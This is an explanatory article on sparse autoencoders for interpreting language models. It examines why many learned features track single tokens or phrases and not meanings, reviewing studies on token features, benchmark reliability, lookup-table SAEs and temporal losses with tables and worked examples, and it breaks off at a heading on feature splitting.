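# Why sparse autoencoders find token features in language models, and whether temporal contrastive losses recover meaning

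## What does a sparse autoencoder extract from a language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal state of a large language model into parts that people can try to name. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its parts. Two papers gave the technique its present form in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) applied it to small open models of the Pythia family, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) applied it to a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic.

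Researchers hoped that the parts a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts, called features, would correspond to concepts, but many features instead follow a particular word, punctuation mark or grammatical role. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to treating every token separately, and proposes a variant, the T-SAE, that encourages some features to stay similar from one token to the next. How accurate this explanation is and how well the T-SAE works depend on what an SAE computes and how researchers score the result.

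### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in this running list, which engineers call the residual stream. Part of what it adds comes from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention, and part comes from computation at the token's own position. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token.

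An activation is the vector a model computes at one token position in one layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in SAE research, has 26 layers, and each of its activations has 2,304 entries. Many SAE papers use activations from layer 12, where a sentence of twelve tokens yields twelve vectors. Because of attention, each vector can hold information about all earlier tokens as well as its own.

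Neurons, the single entries of an activation vector, are mostly poor units for interpreting a language model. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so when there are more features than that, some directions overlap and activity along one affects the readings for others. Cunningham and colleagues note that superposition helps only if each feature is rarely active, since otherwise the interference cancels the benefit.

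Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models that could not use it, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy case of one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it ends with the neuron that fires for both.

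### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE looks for directions instead of neurons. It allows many more directions than the activation has dimensions, and it requires that only a few of them be active at once. It works in two steps:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each feature, and multiplying it by $\mathbf{x}$ gives each feature a score, which is high when the activation points in that row's direction. The bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the scores, which sets how high a score must be for the feature to count as active. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros. The result, $\mathbf{f}$, is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each column of the decoder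 matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds up the results and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

A feature is one entry in a learned dictionary, consisting of a direction and its strength at each token. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, prefer to include the encoder row as well, because it determines when the feature activates, while the decoder column determines what the feature then contributes.

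Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE should give up for a shorter list of active features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 features. Neither term contains a label or a concept, so names for the features have to be added after training.

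In a made-up example, the activation has three entries, $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4, 6)$, and the dictionary has five features. Both biases are zero. Each encoder row equals the matching decoder column, as in the design of Cunningham and colleagues. The SAE keeps only the two highest scores.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | none |
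| B | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | none |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 | (0, 0, 6) |
| D | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| E | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | none |

The score of D, for instance, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The contributions of C and D add up to (3, 4, 6), which reconstructs the vector exactly. Features A, B and C could also have rebuilt it, with strengths 3, 4 and 6. That would take three features instead of two and a total strength of 13 instead of 11, so the sparsity term favours C and D. Keeping every positive score would have given (6, 8, 6), because A and B duplicate what D supplies.

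### BatchTopK and Matryoshka training

The rule "keep the two highest" simplifies a choice that real SAEs make in several ways. The penalty on total strength also shrinks the features that ought to be active, which hurts the reconstruction. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ largest strengths at every token, which is rigid because some tokens carry more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore applied the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of $n$ activations, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the batch's $n \times k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so tokens have $k$ active features on average, but the number varies from token to token. In the paper's tests, some activations used a single feature and others more than 80. After training, there is no batch to compare with, so the SAE selects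 features using a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches. Bhalla and colleagues use BatchTopK with $k = 20$, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it compares.

Sparsity also distorts what a dictionary contains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes three distortions that get worse as dictionaries grow. A general feature for punctuation marks may disappear and be replaced by separate features for commas, periods and question marks. A feature for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once a "Lily" feature exists, because one active feature is sparser than two. This is called absorption. Features for "red" and "triangle" may merge into one for red triangles.

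Their remedy nests dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. For a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the first $m_1$ features must rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first $m_2$ must, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - (W_{\text{dec}}^{0:m}\,\mathbf{f}_{0:m} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2$$

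where $0{:}m$ means "the first $m$ features only". (A small extra term, common to SAEs of this type, revives features that have stopped firing.) A small first part has no room for a "Lily" feature and does better with general ones, while later features can specialise without taking over the general features' work. The price is slightly worse reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs and found Matryoshka models best on five of eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, although they trailed the TopK and BatchTopK models on reconstruction. They do not cure everything: *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. Nor does a general feature have to be about meaning. "Punctuation mark" is about as general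 as a feature can get.

### Names and scores

Training produces thousands of numbered features without descriptions. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and ask a person or, far more often, another language model what those texts have in common. GPT-4's labels for the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list from one layer of a Pythia model include "legal terms and court case references" and "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'".

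The autointerpretability score measures how well such a description predicts where the feature is active. Cunningham and colleagues had the language model predict the feature's strength on further texts from the description alone, then computed the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The description for the letter W scored 0.55 and the one for legal terms scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description failed to predict the feature's activity. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a judge model is given the description and fourteen passages, four that activate the feature and ten drawn at random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the judge's accuracy. A judge that always answered "inactive" would get about ten of the fourteen right, so even an uninformative description can score about 70%.

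A good score means that the description fits where the feature fires. It doesn't show what the feature does inside the model, which is why Liu and Deng call descriptions of this kind correlational. A shallow feature can also score well. For example, a feature that fires only on the word "the" is very easy to describe and could get a near-perfect score.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures reconstruction:

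$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the SAE's average squared error and the denominator is the error from always guessing the mean activation, so an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means the SAE does no better than guessing the mean. FVE measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, but not whether its dictionary contains the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and most rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and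 Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same gap between reconstruction and feature quality in larger and more realistic artificial data.

A sparse probe tests whether a few features can predict a property that people have already labelled, such as whether a text is about biology. The researcher computes each feature's average strength on the positive and on the negative examples, picks the $k$ features with the largest difference, and trains a simple classifier on only those. If it works at $k = 1$, a single feature separates the two classes well. This doesn't show whether the model itself uses the feature, what the SAE captures beyond the labelled properties, or whether the SAE was worth training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ran probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, a selection procedure chose between SAE probes and ordinary classifiers on the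 raw activations. It chose the SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance on held-out data was slightly lower than when only the ordinary classifiers were available.

Small differences in SAE benchmark scores call for some caution. Korznikov and colleagues kept either the feature directions or the encoder at or near random values, and the resulting SAEs still scored 0.87 on autointerpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one standard SAE five times and concluded that two single autointerpretability scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure he tested, but even it separated variants of one design poorly. Chanin describes SAEs as still a core tool of interpretability in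 2026, but researchers now dispute how good their features are and whether simpler supervised methods would work better.

### Four kinds of information in one sentence

Bhalla and colleagues use the example sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." When the model reaches "plants", it has processed six words of context, and the activation at that word can hold at least four kinds of information.

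| Kind of information | At the word "plants" | A different place that shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | the word "plants" | "plants" in "she plants tomatoes" |
| Grammatical role | plural noun before its verb | "banks" in "banks convert deposits into loans" |
| Subject | plant biology | "chlorophyll" in another textbook |
| Passage identity | this particular passage | "sunlight", two words later |

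Subject and passage identity are easy to confuse because every token of a short passage usually shares both. They can be distinguished when a second passage covers the same subject. Bhalla and colleagues labeled subject, passage and part of speech separately in their tests, which used exam questions. The subject label was the question's category, the passage label was the question's number, and an automatic tagger labeled each token's part of speech. They call the passage label "contextual" information.

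A shallow feature responds to the current token, a short phrase or a grammatical role. A semantic feature follows a subject or meaning across different wordings. It would fire on both "plants" and "chlorophyll" in the table, but not on the verb in the tomato sentence just because it is spelled like "plants". Calling a feature shallow does not mean that it is false or that the SAE made a mistake.

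Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes, alongside two others for the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". When they removed the first feature from the model's activations, the prediction of "s" as the next token fell the most. This is what we would expect if the model uses the feature to complete possessives and words like "let's".

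## How many features follow tokens rather than meanings?

One public dictionary appears to have 58 features for the word "the". Bhalla and colleagues list them in an appendix, after searching the feature descriptions for layer 12 of a Matryoshka SAE on Neuronpedia. This website hosts dictionaries with machine-written labels for their features. The model is probably Gemma-2-2B, whose public Matryoshka SAE they use elsewhere in the paper. They also point to a feature labeled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary from Google's GemmaScope collection.

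The list shows that such features exist and that one dictionary can hold dozens of them, but it is weak evidence that they are common. A search for "the" can only return features about "the", and the paper reports no comparable search for a subject such as chemistry. The feature numbers run past 32,000, so 58 features are less than 0.2% of the dictionary. "The" is also one of the most frequent words in English, so it is likely to have duplicates. The list also doesn't show how the 58 features differ. A feature for "the" in legal documents would carry some information about the subject, but it would appear on the same list as a feature for "the" at the start of a sentence. To estimate how common shallow features are, researchers would need to apply a fixed rule to every feature or to a random sample.

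### Features tied to a single word

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied a rule of this kind to 3.9 million features from six models. For each feature they took the 20 strongest activations and the tokens on which these occurred. A "single-token" feature has to meet three conditions:

- The strongest activation exceeds the second strongest by at least 30% of its own value (the "gap").
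- One word, ignoring capitals, fills at least 60% of the 20 places (the "purity").
- The token is a complete word and not a fragment.

The dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, have 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, and 364 features meet the three conditions. These include first-layer features for "Manhattan", "triangle" and "Egyptian". Other thresholds give very different counts.

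| Rule | Features | Published share | Share of all 294,912 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0.2, purity 0.5, fragments allowed | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Gap 0.3, purity 0.6, fragments allowed | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| Gap 0.3, purity 0.6, whole words only | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| Gap 0.4, purity 0.7, whole words only | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

The published percentages divide a count from all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. The last column divides the same counts by the number of features in all twelve layers, as most readers would expect. Much of the range depends on whether word fragments are excluded, because excluding them removes more than nine in ten of the features that pass the other two tests.

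The results also suggest that "the" is not a typical case. Across the six models, 52% of single-token features were for content nouns and under 5% were for function words. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, two thirds of these features were for words ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency.

The other 98% or 99% of features are not necessarily semantic. Cho and colleagues put everything that fails their rule into one group, which they call polysemantic. That group would include features for plural nouns, a stock phrase or plant biology. Their count of single-token features is therefore closer to a minimum for shallow features than to an estimate, though it isn't a strict minimum because the rule covers only the 20 strongest activations. A feature that is strongest on "Egyptian" but weakly active on "pharaoh" and "Nile" could still count as single-token.

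### Removing single-word features

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models use these features. To select features in a way that works on every SAE, they compared each feature's direction with the model's embedding of every token and chose features unusually close to one token's embedding. They then subtracted each feature's contribution from the activation wherever the feature was active, and recorded the change in that token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). The controls were other features of similar strength from the same SAE.

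| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 96% |

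In 178 of 208 layers, removing a feature lowered its token's score more than removing a control did. The last column gives the share of features whose token stays within twice its earlier rank when the researchers read a prediction directly from the same layer. A high share suggests that other features carry the same information.

Most of the effects were small. Only 13% of the features for content nouns moved the score by more than 0.1, which changes the odds of the token by about a tenth. Removing features for numbers and function words lowered the score more, by an average of 0.52 and 0.22. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop rose from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. But removing early features disturbed the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones did.

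These features were chosen for their resemblance to a token's embedding, so removing them might lower that token's score almost automatically. But when Cho and colleagues compared them with other features equally close to an embedding, the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests. This is decent evidence that single-word features reflect something the model uses in its computation, and that a dictionary without them would describe the model less accurately.

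The comparison between SAE families is less certain. Cho and colleagues attribute the high recovery under LlamaScope to the way its SAEs were trained, but no model in the table has both LlamaScope and another family, so the difference could come from the model instead. Two Gemma models have SAEs from two families, which allows a better comparison. For the same 627 tokens, removing the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more than removing the GemmaScope feature. How much a single-word feature matters therefore depends partly on which SAE the researcher uses.

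### Candidate reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) report much higher shares in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Other researchers had looked for "reasoning features" by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text. Such solutions are full of stock expressions like "Wait" and "Let's", so a feature that follows one of these words would look like a reasoning feature.

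The main experiments used three layers each of Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B, with dictionaries of 16,384 features, and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with a dictionary of 65,536. For each layer, Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts, in chunks of 64 tokens, and kept the 100 features that best separated the two groups. They did this once with hard mathematics problems and once with general questions, which gave 14 sets of 100 features.

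The token-injection test took the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, typically three in a 64-token passage. It used eight ways of inserting them and kept the largest effect. A feature counted as sensitive to tokens if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations and the rise was statistically significant.

A second measure, the concentration score, is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Ma and colleagues call a feature highly token-dependent if the score is above 0.5. The table shows how many features out of 100 met each criterion.

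| Model and layer | Maths: sensitive to inserted tokens | Maths: concentrated | General: sensitive to inserted tokens | General: concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 79 | 41 | 83 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 45 | 30 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 75 | 41 | 64 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 90 | 32 | 79 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 90 | 47 | 78 | 69 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 89 | 48 | 72 | 71 |
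| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), 19 | 77 | 52 | 59 | 69 |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features were sensitive to inserted tokens, and between 30% and 78% were highly token-dependent. The two measures often gave conflicting results. In all seven rows, fewer features were highly token-dependent on the maths texts than on the general texts, but in five of those rows, more features were sensitive to inserted tokens on the maths texts. This is possible because a few words can activate a feature that is also active on many other words.

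The 45% to 90% range includes weak effects, and keeping the best of eight attempts raises it. If we count only large effects (at least 0.8 standard deviations), the range is 23% to 66%. The results for Gemma-2-2B are more relevant to the T-SAE, because Ma and colleagues tested layer 13 and Bhalla and colleagues train on layer 12. At layer 13, 56% of the maths candidates and 43% of the general ones were sensitive to inserted tokens, but only 2% and 1% showed a large effect.

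Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens in the main experiments. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature detects and to write, in up to ten rounds per feature, two kinds of counterexample: ordinary text that activates the feature strongly, and a paraphrase of the reasoning that leaves it nearly inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B activated strongly on both worked arithmetic and instructions for packing china, which said to wrap the plates "separately" and cushion the cups "individually". It was nearly inactive on paraphrases of the arithmetic that avoided such wording.

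They also offer a simplified mathematical account of why SAEs might behave this way. In it, an activation from a reasoning text is the sum of a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a part that varies with how the reasoning is phrased:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the cue's direction, and $\mathbf{g}$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The usual sparsity penalty shrinks the strength along every direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both 1, that there are 100 other directions, and that $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The cue's strength falls to 0.8. The varying part has a typical strength of 0.1 in each direction, so the penalty removes nearly all of it, leaving about 1% of its squared length on average. This happens even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.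 But this model is built on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own apart from the cue, and much of the dispute is over whether that is true of real language models.

I would trust the study's negative result more than its percentages: there is good reason to doubt that these particular features detect reasoning.

 

The percentages describe top-ranked candidates, not a random sample of the dictionary. Ranking features by how well they separate reasoning from ordinary text favours those tied to stock expressions, so the percentages for the whole dictionary could be quite different. Several of the rejected features also respond to a whole style of writing, in which a first-person narrator announces each step, rather than to one token or a short phrase. Reasoning is an activity rather than a subject like plant biology, so a dictionary could lack features for reasoning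 and still have them for subjects. Ma and colleagues put only candidate reasoning features through the counterexample procedure, so we don't know how often a true subject feature would survive it.

### Evidence of more abstract features

Bhalla and colleagues cite *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) to support the claim that SAE features are often token-specific. That study did not measure a token bias, and some of its results count against the claim. Menon and colleagues trained small two-block models on three artificial languages, then trained SAEs on the output of the first block. The languages were matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and a simple fragment of English grammar.

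In the bracket language, one feature was active only when the number of unclosed brackets passed a threshold. In the arithmetic language, another was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. The current token alone doesn't determine either condition, so these features depend on context. The English fragment yielded shallow features, one for each part of speech. None of the three languages has subject matter or meanings of the ordinary kind, so the study can't show whether SAEs miss them.

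The features did not seem to control the models' behaviour. When Menon and colleagues forced the arithmetic feature to a high value, zero or a negative value, the model still produced the number of expressions the sequence required. Forcing the adjective feature had essentially no visible effect on the mix of word types. The results also varied greatly with the training set-up. SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty consistently failed to find interpretable features, but TopK SAEs found them. As a remedy, Menon and colleagues proposed a training term that treats tokens from the same sequence as sharing hidden causes, which makes their work a forerunner of the T-SAE.

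The T-SAE paper provides some of the evidence for ordinary language. To compare methods of steering a model's output, Bhalla and colleagues matched about 30 T-SAE features with similar features in two Matryoshka dictionaries trained without a temporal loss. The labels in those dictionaries include "psychological concepts", "medical research studies" and "references to counseling and therapeutic services". Cho and colleagues summarise earlier work on large dictionaries, which reported features ranging from named entities and syntax patterns to abstract concepts.

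This evidence has the same weakness as the list of "the" features, since the researchers went looking for matches. A label also doesn't prove what a feature follows. A feature labelled "vaccines" might be active throughout an article on immunisation, or only on the word "vaccine". Standard SAEs probably find some semantic features, but lists of labels can't show how many.

### Layer, dictionary size and model size

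The published percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. For Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues report that 0.47% of features are single-token, while Ma and colleagues found that about half of their candidates were sensitive to inserted tokens. Both figures can be correct. Cho and colleagues searched whole dictionaries for features that one word dominates, then divided the count by the size of a single layer. Ma and colleagues used 100 features per test, chosen because they separate two kinds of text, and counted any feature whose activation a few words could raise slightly.

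Comparisons within one study are more informative. In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 single-token features are in the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine a word with its context. Ma and colleagues measured concentration in every layer of Gemma-3-4B and found it lowest in the middle layers. Most SAE research uses middle layers, so the shallow features reported there don't simply come from looking too early in the model. The injection test shows a less regular pattern, with a clear dip at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B but similar results across the three layers of Gemma-3-4B.

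Cho and colleagues also compared several SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that most had between 0.92% and 0.99% single-token features. They conclude that the design makes little difference at that depth. However, this comparison used the embedding-based method, which considers only the top 1% of features in each layer by one of its measures. No design could have scored much above 1%, so the similar scores are weak evidence of how common single-token features are.

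Larger dictionaries do not seem to reduce the share of single-token features. For GPT-2 Small, an eightfold increase in dictionary size raised the published share from 0.8% to 1.48%. This fits the tendency of general features to split into specific ones as a dictionary grows. Semantic features could also become more numerous.

The published share of single-token features falls as models get larger, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. Only the two Gemma models share a tokenizer and a dictionary size, so the evidence for the trend is mainly the comparison between them. Llama-3.1-8B appears to have almost no single-token features under the same rule, but a conversion applied to its SAEs changed the activation strengths that the rule depends on. The method based on embeddings found 2,872 single-token features in Llama-3.1-8B.

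The reasoning study only partly supports an effect of model size. At the same layer number, fewer candidates were sensitive to inserted tokens in Gemma-3-12B than in Gemma-3-4B in five of six comparisons. Yet Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model in the study, had a lower share of token-sensitive candidates than Gemma-3-4B at every layer tested. The two generations of Gemma differ in training and SAEs as well as size, so these results can't isolate the effect of size.

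## Why does rebuilding one token at a time favour such features?

An SAE's training loss is lower when reconstruction is accurate and few features are active, whatever those features mean. If many features track words, tracking words must be an efficient way to lower the loss. The two main explanations are that common words and phrases dominate the training data, and that the sparsity rule favours features that combine a word with its context. It is also possible that the SAE is accurate and the language model itself mostly tracks words.

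### Common words and phrases

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, 35–45% of the features mainly rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens. These groups overlap because a feature can respond to a token both alone and in a pair.

Part of their explanation is that the current token and its near neighbours account for much of an activation. When they let GPT-2 Small use only the last three tokens of a text, its activations in every layer usually stayed close to those for the full text. They also compared activations from full prompts with the activation that each token produces on its own. In every model and layer they tested, the closest match was the prompt's last token or a near-identical one in more than 20% of cases. The models included Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000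 tokens. In the remaining cases, the context had moved the activation closer to some other token.

The rest of their explanation is about frequency. In OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, many short phrases are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary phrase. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a dictionary reduces it most by rebuilding the most common activations well. Consistent with this, the SAEs in layers 5, 8 and 11 rebuilt more common tokens more accurately and with fewer active features. This trend was weaker for pairs of tokens.

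Frequency alone can't explain a preference for words over subjects. If one token in a hundred came from a text about biology, a biology feature would be active more often than a feature for almost any single word. Frequency favours words only if the word accounts for a larger part of the activation than the subject does. The comparisons with single tokens suggest that the word often does, though they don't measure how much the subject accounts for.

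The headline percentages are also rough. In layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token on its own. Dooms and Wilhelm used these responses to predict which tokens would activate each feature. The strongest predicted token was correct for 39% of the features, and at least one predicted token was correct for 66%. If these are shares of the 76%, they come to about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary. Even 30% is far more than Cho and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, but Cho and colleagues used a stricter rule. A feature that responds to "recipe" on its own would fail their rule if it responded just as strongly to many other words.

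### A lookup table for tokens

If rebuilding common tokens takes up much of the dictionary, giving that job to another component should free features for other things. Dooms and Wilhelm tested this by adding a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. Its vector in the table starts out close to the activation the token produces on its own, and training then adjusts it. The encoder still receives the whole activation, but the features only have to rebuild what the table leaves out.

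On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, these tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active features. The comparison slightly favours tokenized SAEs, because the table's vector doesn't count as an active feature and the table roughly doubles the memory an SAE needs. Tokenized SAEs also reached the ordinary SAEs' final accuracy 6 to 10 times sooner in training.

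The improvement carried over to Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the model's activations at layer 12 with an ordinary TopK reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the tokenized version. At layer 20 the figures were 15.5% and 12.1%, so the relative gain was smaller at the later layer. These SAEs trained on 70 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm say was too few.

Better reconstruction doesn't show that the features are more meaningful. However, fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized SAEs responded strongly to any single token on its own. The researchers also rated 20 features by hand, without knowing which SAE they came from. They scored each feature from 1 to 5 for complexity, where 1 means a single token and 5 means deep semantics, and for consistency, which is how well the feature keeps to one pattern.

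| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Complexity rose in both comparisons, but 20 features are too few for firm conclusions, as Dooms and Wilhelm say. RES-JB scored 2.5 without a lookup table, so other differences in training may matter nearly as much as the table.

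They also list roughly the first 25 features of a tokenized TopK SAE. Only one, for film storylines, follows the overall theme of a text. Most of the others follow pairs of tokens, parts of words or short phrases. The table removed most of the features for single tokens, but features for short phrases seem to have replaced many of them. Rebuilding common tokens is therefore a well-supported cause of single-token features, at least in these small and older models. There is much less evidence that removing this cause produces features for topics.

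### Sparsity and combined features

The sparsity rule can favour shallow features even if every word is equally common. In a made-up example, each activation is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one for the topic with strength 1 and one for the current token with strength 3. An SAE can rebuild the activation exactly either by giving each part its own feature or by using one feature that points in the combined direction.

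| | Separate features | Combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1 and 3 | √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 |
| Sparsity penalty | 4 | 3.16 |
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| Features needed for 10 topics and 100 tokens | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

The combined feature lowers the penalty by about a fifth. A BatchTopK SAE has no such penalty, but combining the parts lets another feature be active. Combined features require a larger dictionary, but 1,000 of them fit easily in an SAE with 16,384 features. The standard loss doesn't reward a feature for staying active at the next token, so it doesn't favour a topic feature for being reusable.

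The combined feature would look shallow, because its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the token and only 0.32 with the topic, and it is active on one word in one kind of text. A feature for "plants" in biology texts would be inactive at the next word, even though the topic hasn't changed. The information about biology is still in the dictionary, but spread over 100 features. A sparse probe that can use only one of them would miss most biology tokens.

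Combined features work less well on real activations. Each one fixes the ratio between topic and token at 1 to 3, so it makes errors when the topic is stronger or weaker. Real vocabularies are also much larger. Combining 256,000 tokens with only 10 topics would take 2.56 million features, so an SAE has room for combinations only for some words. Common words should benefit most, since the saving recurs each time the word appears. That would help explain why one dictionary has 58 features for "the". This explanation fits less well with Cho and colleagues' finding that function words make up under 5% of single-token features. However, a feature for "the" in mathematics would not obviously show the gap in activations that their rule requires.

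A small dictionary has no room for all these combinations, but it may still favour token features. Suppose it can hold only ten features. With no features, the squared error in the example is 1² + 3² = 10. Ten topic features would lower it by 1 at every token. Ten token features would lower it by 9, but only when one of their tokens appears. If all 100 tokens are equally common, that happens a tenth of the time, for an average reduction of 0.9, slightly less than topic features give. If the ten most common tokens make up 30% of the text, the average reduction is 2.7, well above that of topic features. The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE therefore favour general features, but not necessarily topics.

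### Feature splitting

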